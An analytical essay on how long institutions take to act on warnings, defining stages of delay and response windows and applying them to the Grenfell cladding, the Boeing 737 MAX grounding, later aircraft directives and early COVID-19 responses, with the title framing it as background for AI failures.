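# How long institutions take to act on warnings, and whether that delay limits the response to AI failures

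## What is being timed, and when a delay matters

Institutional delay is the time between the first sign that a product, system or situation will cause serious harm and the removal of the danger. Economists study it in the handling of recessions, and political scientists study it in the run-up to wars. It can also be measured for artificial intelligence, since companies and governments learn of failures some time before they correct them. The length of a delay means little unless one knows what took up the time and how much time was available to act.

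The cladding on English tower blocks is a well-documented example. In 2001 the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a British testing body, set fire to a wall covered in aluminium composite panels, in this case thin aluminium sheets around a plastic core. Within five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, and the testers stopped early because it was too dangerous to continue. A report on 14 tests of different claddings and renders reached government officials in September 2002 and described these panels as among the worst performers, according to Civil Service World's *Grenfell Inquiry*. Sarah Colwell of the BRE later told the Grenfell public inquiry that the results went to government to "alert and identify" the problem, according to the BBC's *Grenfell Tower*. On 14 June 2017 fire spread up Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in London that had been refurbished with similar panels, and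 72 people died.

What followed was quick at first. The timeline in the National Audit Office's *Investigation into remediating dangerous cladding on high-rise buildings* (2020), the work of Britain's public spending watchdog, shows that within eight days the housing ministry had asked social landlords to look for ACM, opened a testing service and issued advice on temporary precautions. Money to replace the panels came later: £400 million for social housing in May 2018 and around £200 million for private blocks in May 2019. The minister then in office expected owners to finish by June 2020, exceptional cases aside. At the end of April 2020 they had finished 149 buildings out of 456. The latest count, in MHCLG's *Building Safety Remediation* (2026), the ministry's monthly data release, puts the total at 478 out of 516 on 30 July 2026, with work yet to start on 14 (two of them vacant). On 12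 November 2026 a committee of MPs was still questioning witnesses about a bill to speed up the removal of dangerous cladding, a hearing that the journalist Peter Apps (2026) described in *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?*

### The stages of a delay

A *warning sign* is information, available at the time, that should make a competent observer think it more likely that something will cause serious harm. The 2001 fire test was one. The *awareness date* is the day on which records show that a named body had the warning. For the British government, this was in September 2002 at the latest. *Corrective action* is a step that removes or contains the hazard, such as a grounding, a recall, a lockdown or the rollback of a software update. Announcements and inquiries do not count. An *interim measure* is a partial step that a body takes while it prepares the full correction,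 such as the advice issued eight days after the fire.

Three stretches of time lie between the first warning sign and the end of the hazard. *Recognition time* runs until the responsible body accepts that there is a problem. *Decision time* runs from that acceptance until someone with authority orders corrective action, and *implementation time* from the order until the hazard is actually gone or contained. The total delay is their sum:

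total delay = recognition time + decision time + implementation time

For the cladding, recognition took about 16 years, from the test in 2001 to the week after the fire. Officials had the test results for most of that period, so the awareness date came almost 15 years before recognition ended. Decision time is harder to determine because the ministry has always held building owners responsible for the work, so its funding announcements are the nearest thing to an order. If those announcements count as the decision, it took 11 months for social housing and nearly two years for private blocks. Implementation had then run for more than eight years by July 2026 and was still going, which brings the delay so far to about 25 years. Statisticians call this a *censored case*, meaning that the problem was still uncorrected when the data were collected, so its full delay is unknown.

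Each of these dates involves a judgement, and the choice of starting date can change the measured delay a great deal, as it does for the Boeing 737 MAX. The end date also matters, because counting until the last building is safe gives a much longer delay than counting until most are safe, since owners had dealt with 88% of the known ACM buildings by August 2024.

### Where the idea comes from

The division into stages comes from economics. Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, published in June 1948, proposed a system of taxes and benefits that would counter booms and slumps automatically. To argue that automatic reactions would work better than deliberate ones, he split the "total lag" into the time between when action is needed and when the need is recognized, the time between recognition and action, and the time between action and its effects.

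The split let him compare policies that looked equally good in theory. A central bank can buy or sell securities very quickly, but the effects come slowly. Public spending takes the longest to start but then puts people to work almost immediately. Friedman suggested that, as a first approximation, measures that can be taken sooner take longer to work. He called much of this analysis conjectural and said that no trustworthy evidence existed on the length of the last lag.

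Friedman's boundaries differ slightly from the ones above. He counted printing new tax forms and informing taxpayers as part of the lag before action, so his second lag covers decision time and part of implementation time. He also allowed the first lag to be negative, since a government with accurate forecasts could act before the need arose, but the record of forecasters persuaded him that governments should not try. He worried that a stimulus might arrive only after the economy had recovered by itself and so add a fresh disturbance. With hazards, late action usually still helps, as stripping the panels from a tower makes it safer even ten years late.

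Later textbooks kept the scheme but divided the delay differently. OpenStax's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy* lists a recognition lag, a legislative lag and an implementation lag. Chiang, in another economics textbook, lists recognition, decision and implementation lags, preceded by an information lag, which is the one to six months that policymakers wait for usable data. The sum above leaves out the information lag because it counts only from when a warning sign exists. As a result, a body that monitors badly will receive its warnings late, and its measured delay may look short for that reason alone.

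The textbooks also show that these delays can outlast a recession, which is why economists cared about them. Chiang puts the implementation lag for a new spending programme at 18 to 24 months or more. The four American recessions that OpenStax lists between 1969 and 1982 lasted from about half a year to 16 months. Even if the government had recognised each recession and approved the spending on the day it began, a programme on that schedule would have come after the recession ended.

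Economists mostly assumed that action would come eventually, but writers on conflict prevention could not. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, a report for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, George and Holl (1997) saw no disagreement among specialists that preventive action has no chance without early warning of a crisis. The problem in their title is how to get from a warning to action, which other scholars called the "warning-response gap". Over the following decade, forecasts of political crises became much more accurate, but the people who built the forecasting systems still complained that decision makers used them too little. Better forecasts can shorten recognition time, but they do not by themselves shorten decision time, which in the worst cases never ends.

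Intelligence services still tend to treat warning and response together. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, describes a single warning-response process in which a service communicates a threat to prompt and enable a response. This is a sensible way to instruct analysts, who might otherwise think their job ends when they file a report. It is less helpful for measurement, because the analyst and the minister work in different offices, and a single figure for the whole process doesn't show which of them accounted for the delay.

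### The response window and the three cases

A delay of 25 years sounds damning and a delay of two days sounds excellent, but neither figure settles whether the response came in time. For that the total delay, D, needs comparing with two other lengths of time. The *response window*, W, is the time from the first warning sign until the harm can no longer be kept below a stated level. The *technical minimum*, T, is the shortest total delay that the available equipment and methods allow if nobody hesitates. D can equal T but never be less. That leaves three possibilities:

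- W is shorter than T. Technology is the limit, and the most decisive institution in the world would still be late.
- W lies between T and D. The means to act in time exist, and the institution is the limit.
- W is longer than D. There is time enough.

In an invented example, a company that makes drug pumps for hospitals learns that a software fault occasionally makes the pumps deliver a double dose. Its engineers confirm the fault the same day, so recognition time is zero. Approving the corrected software takes 40 days and installing it takes 2. D is therefore 42 days and T is 2 days, assuming the 40 days are all waiting.

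Suppose first that the window is 1 day. Even with instant approval, the correction would arrive on day 2, a day late. Reforming the approval committee would not help, and the company would do better to look for a faster way to make the pumps safe, perhaps a remote switch that stops them.

With a window of 20 days, the correction could have arrived 18 days early but instead arrives 22 days late. To meet the window, approval has to take 18 days or less. Installing the correction in one day instead of two would only reduce D to 41 days. Approval is therefore the *binding limit*, the stage that makes the response miss its window, so that shortening any other stage would not be enough. The claim that slow institutions prevent a timely response to AI failures means that the windows for those failures fall between T and D.

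If the window is 60 days, the 42-day response arrives 18 days early. Faster approval would still spare some patients, but it would not change whether the company meets its limit. The wait may also be useful, because a few weeks of checking can catch *false alarms*, which lead to costly action against a hazard that was not real. Even when the hazard is real, acting faster can create other risks. The National Audit Office's *Dangerous cladding* (2024) found that the housing ministry had begun paying some applicants in advance to try to speed up removal, which exposed taxpayers to more risk of fraud.

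Real cases are more complicated than the pump example, partly because approval is rarely all waiting. If 6 of the 40 days go on a safety test that no responsible engineer would skip, T rises from 2 days to 8, and the technology itself is too slow to meet a 5-day window. Loc (2026), in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*, reported that England's Building Safety Regulator was taking 33 weeks to process approvals. We can't tell how much of those 33 weeks belongs to T without knowing how long engineers spend reading the plans and how long the plans sit in a queue.

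Comparing similar cases can help separate physical causes of delay from legal and administrative ones. The National Audit Office found that by April 2020, owners had fully replaced the panels on 66.7% of affected student blocks and 46.8% of those in social housing, but only 13.5% of private residential blocks. All had the same type of hazardous cladding. Some causes of delay were physical, including a shortage of contractors and sites that were more complex than expected. Others were legal and administrative. The ministry struggled to find out who owned the private blocks, and its fund required a state aid declaration from every leaseholder. The gap between student and private blocks is hard to explain by building work alone, though private owners also had to wait a year longer for public money.

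Some late responses have no single binding limit. If the pump company takes 20 days to accept that the fault exists, 20 to approve the correction and 2 to install it, the total is again 42 days. To meet a 25-day window, it must save 17 days. It could save all 17 in either of the two long stages, so neither is binding by itself.

Grenfell is a clearer case. In hindsight, the window for preventing the fire was about 16 years, starting with the 2001 test. After the fire, the government took a little over 17 months to lay regulations banning combustible cladding on new residential high-rises. To protect Grenfell, a ban would also have had to cover refurbishments, which might have taken longer to draft. Even three times as long would have been well within the window, so the limit was institutional.

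### How much harm is acceptable

The pump example left out where the windows of 1, 20 and 60 days came from. Suppose that the fault injures one patient every ten days on average, or 0.1 a day, for as long as it remains. If the company will accept H injuries in total, the window is

W = H / 0.1

Accepting two injuries gives a window of 20 days, and accepting six gives 60. A company that will tolerate only 0.1 expected injuries, roughly a one-in-ten chance that anybody is hurt, has one day. All three cases can describe the same fault at the same company, with the same 42 days of delay and 4.2 expected injuries. Whether the delay was too long depends on the accepted level of harm. A claim that an institution "had three weeks to act" is therefore incomplete without a definition of acting in time.

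Setting the level at zero injuries does not avoid the problem, because the pumps can injure someone in the first hour. That leaves no window for a response, so W is shorter than T, and the test attributes the whole failure to the technology even if the committee was very slow. A useful level must be one that a prompt response could have met.

Interim measures lengthen the window. If the hospitals halve the rate of injuries by checking each dose by hand from the first day, a 20-day window becomes a 40-day one. The 42-day response is still two days late. In the tower blocks, many residents paid for a "waking watch", patrols that walk the building looking for fire while the cladding stays up. The median cost in 2020 was £11,361 per building per month, according to the National Audit Office. Because the patrols don't make the wall less flammable, they lengthen the window only for as long as someone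 keeps paying for them.

Officials have also had to choose a level of harm for the cladding, and they have changed it over time. The first programme covered ACM on buildings of 18 metres and above. In November 2019 fire broke out at the Cube, a student block in Bolton that was just under that height and had a different combustible cladding. The government's expert panel then advised that some cladding systems are unsafe at any height. The ministry now tracks 4,697 buildings of 11 metres and over with unsafe cladding of all kinds. Owners have finished work on 39% of them, compared with 93% of the original ACM group. A 2022 policy change loosened the standard by making more use of cheaper precautions such as sprinklers. It also allowed flammable cladding to stay where the risk is low or "tolerable", so a building can now count as dealt with while the panels remain. Developers and freeholders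 argue over what "tolerable" means for a particular block, which delays the work.

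## Choosing the start and end dates: the Boeing 737 MAX

Moving the start date by a year or two would hardly change the 25-year delay for the cladding, but the delay for the Boeing 737 MAX depends almost entirely on the start date chosen. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, grounded the type on 13 March 2019. The grounding took three days if counted from one defensible start date and more than six years if counted from another.

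The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some extreme situations. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If the wing flaps were up and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. On Lion Air flight 610 the sensor wrongly reported a high angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots pulled it back up and MCAS pushed again, more than 20 times, until the aircraft hit the Java Sea on 29 October 2018. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight manual, and the FAA had agreed, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report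 by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

### Four possible start dates

| Start date | Event | Who had the warning | Time to the US grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2012 | Boeing email on a simulator test in which a pilot took over 10 seconds to respond | Boeing | 6 years 4 months |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air crash | Boeing, the FAA and the public | 135 days |
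| 3 December 2018 | FAA risk analysis | FAA staff in Seattle | 100 days |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines crash | Boeing, the FAA and the public | 3 days |

In the 2012 test, Boeing simulated MCAS moving the stabilizer when it should not. Under FAA guidance, pilots should recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer, one that moves without their command, in four seconds. Boeing's own test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing staff noted the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the company could find no record of telling the FAA. Because the regulator did not have the warning, the delay of six years and four months should be attributed to Boeing.

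The MAX carried no paying passengers until May 2017, so the fault could not hurt them during the first four and a half years of the delay. The dangerous period therefore lasted about 22 months. That does little to excuse Boeing, though, because a manufacturer can change a design far more cheaply before it has sold any aircraft.

The Lion Air crash is the natural starting point for measuring the FAA's delay, but officials have given conflicting accounts of what the agency learned from it, and some have contradicted themselves. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the agency after these events, testified in December 2019 that it "really didn't know" the root cause when it assessed the risk. In later written answers, he said that the FAA knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and that by 7 November 2018 it had decided that the permanent remedy was a design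 change. If the written answers are right, recognition took nine days, and the remaining 126 days before the grounding count as decision time.

The date of the risk analysis is uncertain. In the hearing record of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), the FAA says that staff presented the analysis to a review board on 28 November, 12 December and 6 February. Some version must then have existed by 28 November, which would make the interval 105 days instead of 100. The difference is small here, but it could decide whether an institution met its window in a case that depended on a single week.

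Counting from the second crash gives the FAA its shortest delay. That start date makes sense only if the first crash, Lion Air's, was no warning about the aircraft, and at least some officials took that view. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, briefed two senior members of Congress on 14 February 2019, and the FAA described Lion Air to them as a "one-off". By then the agency's own staff had estimated how many more crashes to expect. The fairest start date for the FAA is that of the first crash, 29 October 2018, because a new aircraft had crashed and the agency soon understood why.

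### How the FAA calculated the risk

FAA engineers use a procedure called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to put a number on a safety problem in aircraft already flying. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress required after the MAX crashes, gives the main formula:

fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × probability of an unsafe outcome per occurrence × severity

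An occurrence here is a sensor failure that sets off MCAS. Engineers estimate how many to expect over the remaining life of the fleet, then how often one would end in an accident. To calculate the total risk over the fleet's life, they measure severity as the share of people on board whom such an accident would kill. The result is the expected number of fatal accidents if nobody corrects the problem. If the engineers decide a correction is needed, they also calculate the risk over the next 90 days and over the period needed to carry it out.

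For the MAX, FAA staff assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly and that a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have a life of 30 years. They estimated 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths if MCAS was not changed, even with the FAA's November instructions to pilots in force. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* says the FAA must issue at least an airworthiness directive, a mandatory order to operators, when the result is above 0.02. The MAX result of 15.4 was 770 times that threshold.

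Engineers have no such number for grounding an aircraft. Only the FAA's Administrator can ground one, and the National Academies thought the lack of a fixed threshold was appropriate, provided that the Administrator and senior staff see and understand the results. Bahrami later told investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the MAX analysis. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019.

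The FAA's MAX analysis depended heavily on its 1-in-100 figure for pilot failure. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, recalled having to estimate pilot failure for a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots, got very different answers and settled on 1 in 100 as reasonable. The FAA declined to discuss its MAX analysis with the National Academies' committee, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether its figure had a firmer basis.

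### What the analysis implied for the waiting period

The House committee translated 15 crashes in 30 years into one every two years. At that rate, the chance of a crash between 3 December and 10 March would have been about 13%. But the rate belongs to a fleet of 4,800, and even in March 2019 there were only 387 aircraft. A fairer calculation starts from the risk per aircraft. If each one flies for 30 years, the fleet accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, and

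15.4 crashes / 144,000 aircraft-years = about 0.000107 crashes per aircraft-year

Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the two crashes. Assuming steady deliveries, about 277 were in service on 3 December, and the average up to 10 March was about 332. Over those 97 days the fleet accumulated 88 aircraft-years, so the risk of a crash was about 0.9%. Had deliveries continued at the same pace until the end of July, the total would have been about 272 aircraft-years and the risk 2.9%. These figures could be too low by about half, because a fleet that takes decades to reach 4,800 aircraft accumulates fewer aircraft-years, and 15.4 crashes would then mean a higher crash rate per aircraft-year.

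On the FAA's own numbers, the decision had roughly a 97% chance of avoiding a crash through the end of July. At about 190 deaths per crash, it meant accepting between five and six expected deaths over that period. People can reasonably disagree about whether that was tolerable for an airliner with a known fault, but the risk was much smaller than the figure of 15 crashes first suggests.

Running the calculation backwards also shows what FAA staff must have expected of pilots. If 1 false activation in 100 ends in a crash, 15.4 crashes imply roughly 1,500 false activations over the life of the fleet, or one for every 96 aircraft-years. That predicts about one in the 88 aircraft-years before 10 March, which matches the one that occurred. A single event can't confirm the estimate, but it suggests that the weaker assumption was how often pilots would prevent a crash, not how often sensors would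 fail.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. If 1 pilot in 10 fails, the risk rises to about 9% by 10 March and 25% by the end of July. Boeing's 2012 test was evidence that the failure rate was higher than 1 in 100, but the FAA did not have the test result.

### The four days after the second crash

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off on Sunday, 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. On Monday the FAA issued a notice allowing the MAX to keep flying. The agency acknowledged that others were drawing parallels with the Lion Air crash but said it had no data from which to draw conclusions. It received preliminary flight data the same day, but according to the inspector general's 2023 review, quoted in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, the data were raw and not specific enough to compare with the detailed records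 from Lion Air. Some early information about the aircraft's configuration also suggested that MCAS was not involved.

By Tuesday, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and elsewhere had grounded the aircraft. In the FAA's Seattle office, individual engineers recommended grounding it too while the investigation continued, because the two accidents looked alike to them. Shepardson reported in *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* that one engineer drafted a new risk analysis, which put the risk at over 13 times the agency's guideline. An FAA official noted at the time that the analysis suggested a 25% chance of an accident in 60 days and left only "a matter of days" for a fix. Nobody finished the draft, and managers did not review it. Officials at headquarters and in Seattle chose to wait for better data. At 6:10 that evening,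 the acting Administrator, Daniel Elwell, announced that the agency's review showed "no systemic performance issues".

On Wednesday morning Boeing asked for an urgent call. Its staff showed Bahrami the traces of the two flights laid over each other, and the movements matched. They also had a flap actuator from the wreckage, in the retracted position, which mattered because MCAS works only with the flaps up. Bahrami recalled thanking them, walking to Elwell's office and telling him the FAA needed to ground the fleet. It did so at 3 p.m., also citing newly refined satellite data.

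Political pressure had been building too. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists senators from both parties who wanted the aircraft grounded, and President Trump called for an emergency order on the Wednesday, before the FAA issued it. Bahrami attributed the order to the new evidence, but the timing is consistent with either explanation.

### Two estimates on different bases

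At the rate in the December analysis, a fleet of 387 aircraft would have about a 0.7% risk of a crash in 60 days, compared with 25% in the March draft. If only the pilot assumption changed, about 42 pilots in 100 would have to fail to respond for the risk to reach 25%.

Much of the gap comes from what happened in between. FAA staff made the December estimate after one crash and relied heavily on a judgement about pilots, who by then had written instructions. By 12 March a second crew had crashed with those instructions in force. A risk of around 25% in 60 days is also broadly consistent with two crashes in 22 months of service, although so few crashes prove little by themselves.

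The December and March estimates can't be ranked by how far each exceeded an FAA guideline. The December result was 770 times the level that requires a directive and the March result was 13 times a guideline, yet the March draft described by far the greater immediate danger, so the two multiples must refer to different guidelines. The estimates also differ in standing, since a review board had considered the December analysis three times, while the March analysis was a draft that one engineer wrote without detailed flight data.

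That lack of data was a fair reason to doubt the 25%, but a weaker reason to let the planes keep flying, because it also left the FAA unable to show that the 25% was wrong.

### The FAA's defence and its critics

The FAA defended itself by saying that it acts on data. Its officials were frustrated that foreign regulators grounded the MAX before anyone had data linking the accidents, and Elwell said that none of those regulators had supplied any. Pilots' representatives gave the agency some support. The head of the Southwest pilots' association expressed confidence in the aircraft, and a United representative pointed to 23,000 hours of flying on the MAX 9 without signs of trouble. At an assumed 3,000 hours a year per aircraft, that is less than eight aircraft-years. Based on the December analysis, the chance of even one false activation in that time would have been no more than about one in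 ten.

The FAA also had some reason for caution from an earlier grounding. In 1979 it grounded the DC-10 for a month after a crash in the United States, and investigators later traced the cause to a faulty maintenance procedure, not the design.

The inspector general of the Transportation Department accepted part of the FAA's defence. According to Wallace, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, the inspector general found that waiting for detailed data "aligned with its typical processes", but that those processes were "outdated". The FAA had not updated its main guidance for such assessments in over a decade. It lacked figures on how pilots react in abnormal situations, and its engineers did not all receive the same training or guidance. HSToday lists seven recommendations, including that the agency document how it makes key safety decisions,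 such as whether to ground a fleet. The FAA agreed to all seven.

News reports disagreed about whether headquarters had "overridden" the engineers. AVweb said instead that officials had waited for data. Both descriptions fit the events, because the engineers wanted to ground the aircraft before investigating, and the officials who could have acted on their advice declined to.

Critics focused mostly on the months before March. When the December analysis became public, Koenig reported that Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the FAA had "rolled the dice" with travellers' safety by letting the MAX fly while Boeing overhauled MCAS. Tarek Milleron, whose niece died in the Ethiopian crash, called that analysis "stunningly incompetent".

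The critics were right to look at the months before 10 March. If the 25% estimate was correct, three more days of flights by US airlines, which operated 74 of the 387 aircraft, carried a crash risk of about 0.3%. At the same rate per aircraft, the risk for the whole fleet from 3 December to 10 March would have been about one in three. The three-day wait embarrassed the FAA because other countries had already acted, but most of the risk came earlier, when hardly any regulator was proposing to ground the aircraft.

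The data argument also depends on where the burden of proof lies. The FAA wanted evidence that the two crashes had a common cause before it would ground the MAX. The regulators that acted first thought the crashes were similar enough to stop flights until someone could rule out a common cause. Their approach was better for a new aircraft type that had crashed twice in similar circumstances. If the similarity had turned out to be a coincidence, US airlines would have had 74 aircraft grounded for a few days.

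### Was the November directive a correction?

All the intervals so far end on 13 March 2019. That end date is also debatable, because the FAA had issued an emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November 2018. In it, the FAA listed signs of a faulty sensor and told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. If this directive was the corrective action, the FAA took nine days to act, and the rest of the case is about a correction that failed.

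This view has some merit. The directive was legally binding, and procedures for pilots are an ordinary part of aviation safety. If 99 crews in 100 really would respond correctly, the instructions would remove nearly all of the danger. Bahrami defended the decision on those grounds, arguing that the flight deck's design assumes pilots will intervene.

But the directive did not change the software or mention MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft, and Dickson explained that an unfamiliar term might have confused crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed in written answers to the committee. She pointed out that the directive required no training on MCAS. The signs of an MCAS failure also differed considerably from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, so pilots took longer to work out what was wrong.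 Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, when many of them had asked for information.

Counting the directive as the end of the delay would credit the FAA for an interim step that it knew was incomplete. The agency's staff calculated 15.4 crashes even with the directive in force, so they did not believe that it had removed or contained the hazard. Bahrami acknowledged that the focus on pilots was an interim fix, and the FAA told Congress that it had responded with "interim and permanent steps".

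The value of an interim measure depends on when the permanent one arrives, and that date kept moving. On 27 November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the new software might take "maybe six weeks-ish". The FAA allowed until July 2019 in its assessment, but didn't approve the redesign until November 2020. If the MAX had flown throughout, with steady deliveries and the December rate of risk, the chance of another crash would have reached about 13%. This calculation somewhat overstates the likely wait, because without a second crash the FAA would probably have accepted a simpler fix.

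The redesign took so long partly for technical reasons. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records seven safety issues, a new software architecture that used both flight control computers at once, and tests that ran from 2019 into August 2020. Boeing submitted its final design documents on 16 October 2020, and the FAA approved the design 32 days later.

The end date could also be November 2020, which would make the delay from the Lion Air crash 751 days. That figure measures how long the faulty design lasted, but it overstates how long passengers were exposed to it, because grounding contained the hazard within hours of the order, regardless of the state of the software. The best end date for the American response is therefore 13 March 2019, when the FAA issued that order three days after the second crash, and the best single figure for the FAA's delay is 135 days.

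### Later groundings

The FAA has since acted quickly when an aircraft's failure was visible. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight. The next day the agency grounded 171 aircraft, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). On 24 January it approved an inspection and maintenance process for returning them to service (FAA, 2024). Nobody had to compare flight traces to see that something was wrong, and inspectors could check the other aircraft one by one.

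The FAA responded to the blowout within a day, but even this response looks slow if the start date is an earlier warning about how Boeing was building the aircraft. The agency attributed the incident to "systemic production-quality issues" at Boeing. In December 2019 Ed Pierson, a former manager at the company's 737 factory in Renton, had told the House committee that he never met an FAA employee in his three years there, and had urged the agency to keep a presence in the factory. The FAA increased the number of safety inspectors at Renton in February 2024, a month after the blowout and more than four years after his testimony.

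The FAA took four days to ground the MD-11, an older three-engined aircraft that now carries only cargo. A UPS MD-11 lost its left engine and crashed on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 8 November, long before investigators had finished determining the cause. UPS and FedEx had parked their MD-11s a day earlier on Boeing's recommendation, so most of the fleet had stopped flying before the order.

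Later that month, the Airbus A320 case was almost the reverse, with a slower directive and a faster fix. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down in flight without a command from its pilots. Airbus traced the event to flight-control data that intense solar radiation could corrupt. The European regulator issued an emergency directive on 28 November, 29 days after the event, which was a much longer delay than for the MD-11 or the door plug. Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, but by 1 December airlines had fixed all but about 100. Most could be fixed in a few hours by restoring an earlier version of the software, whereas Boeing had no earlier version of MCAS that it could safely restore.

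Regulators may have learned from the MAX to act before the cause is certain. The MD-11 order is the best evidence for this, although grounding a small cargo fleet costs far less than grounding one of the world's best-selling airliners. The other two cases provide little evidence, since the blowout left little doubt and the A320 directive came only after Airbus had found an explanation.

The older pattern, an interim notice followed much later by a software fix, persists where the danger is less visible. In 2023 bird strikes on two 737 MAX aircraft set off a device that protects the engine from severe loads, and smoke followed. Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026) reported that the inspector general's audit of 21 April 2026 found the FAA had largely followed its own policies, but its review board had not fully resolved several of the accident investigators'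 safety concerns. Simulators did not adequately reproduce the problem for pilots in training. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reported that Boeing was still delivering aircraft that would need the permanent fix. At the time of the audit the case was censored, meaning it had no end date yet, and more than two years had passed.

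## Counting the cost when harm doubles: the first months of COVID-19

For the 737 MAX, each day of waiting carried about as much risk as the day before, and the daily risk rose only as Boeing delivered more aircraft. In an epidemic the cost of waiting compounds, because every infected person can infect others. As long as infections double at a steady pace, a delay multiplies them by

2^(days of delay / doubling time)

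When infections double every 3.5 days, a week's delay means four times as many infections, and a day's delay means 22% more. The number of extra infections from each day's delay grows with the outbreak. Starting from 1,000 infections, the first day of waiting adds about 220. Three weeks later there are 64,000 infections, and one more day adds about 14,000.

Deaths should grow by roughly the same factor. Under a lockdown of a given strength, infections fall at about the same rate however high they were when it began, so a wave that peaks four times as high infects about four times as many people in total.

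Exponential growth also changes the response window. In the drug pump example, tripling the accepted number of injuries tripled the window. In an epidemic the window is

W = doubling time × log2(accepted infections / infections at the first warning)

and tripling the accepted number adds only about five and a half days. People can disagree widely about how much illness a country should tolerate and still face nearly the same deadline. Slowing the spread helps more, since a measure that doubles the doubling time also doubles whatever is left of the window.

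### How fast the virus spread

Neil Ferguson led the epidemic modelling team at Imperial College London, whose work informed the British government. His statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), gives several estimates of the doubling time.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Cost of one day's delay | Cost of a week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
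| Total UK cases announced, 9 to 16 March 2020 | 3.1 days | 25% more infections | 4.8 times as many |
| Daily UK cases, 28 February to 12 March | 3.8 days | 20% more | 3.6 times as many |
| New hospital diagnoses in England, weeks of 16 and 23 March | 4.2 days | 18% more | 3.2 times as many |

Ferguson thought the 3.1-day doubling time was too short, because laboratories were testing more people each day and would have found more cases even if the epidemic had not been growing. The 4.2-day doubling time may be too long, since the government's first restrictions could already have slowed the spread in the later week. The simple factor of four for a week's delay is therefore slightly high for Britain.

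### From the first reports to lockdown

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority reports a cluster of pneumonia cases. Taiwan starts checking passengers on flights from the city |
| 20 January 2020 | Taiwan activates its epidemic command centre |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan |
| 28 January | Ferguson tells British government advisers that cases in China seem to be doubling every three to four days |
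| 30 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency |
| 6 February | Taiwan bars Chinese citizens living in mainland China |
| 9 March | Italy imposes the first national lockdown in Europe |
| 11 March | The WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic |
| 16 March | The British government advises people to avoid unnecessary contact |
| 23 March | The British government orders a lockdown |

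The warning was public almost from the start. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reports that on 2 January ProMed, a service that alerts health workers to new diseases, carried an update about the WHO contacting Beijing over the mystery illness.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, concluded in May 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, when its expert committee first met. The WHO declared it eight days later. At the growth rate Ferguson described, cases in China would have multiplied four to six times over those eight days. But an earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had acted on it, and the panel found that most of them waited through February to see what would happen.

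The British delay is hard to divide into stages. The government accepted early on that there was a danger abroad, and on 7 February it extended testing from travellers with symptoms who had come from Wuhan to those from anywhere in China. It took much longer to accept that it had a large epidemic at home. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* gives 13 March as the date by which it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than previously estimated. If recognition ended then, it took 73 days from the Wuhan report. Decision took another 10 days and implementation one, which makes 84 days in all. (Health agencies have since adopted a target, known as 7-1-7, of 15 days for detecting an outbreak, reporting it and completing the first response.)

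If recognition ended on 30 January instead, it took 30 days and the decision took 53. The total is the same, but most of the delay would be due to ministers and their advisers rather than to a poor supply of information.

Taiwan's recognition time was less than a day, because officials began boarding and checking flights from Wuhan on the day of the first report. Those checks were an interim measure. If the entry ban of 6 February counts as the corrective action, Taiwan's decision time was 37 days, though quarantine and contact tracing were in place for part of that period. In 2020, Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in a population of about 24 million and imposed no national lockdown.

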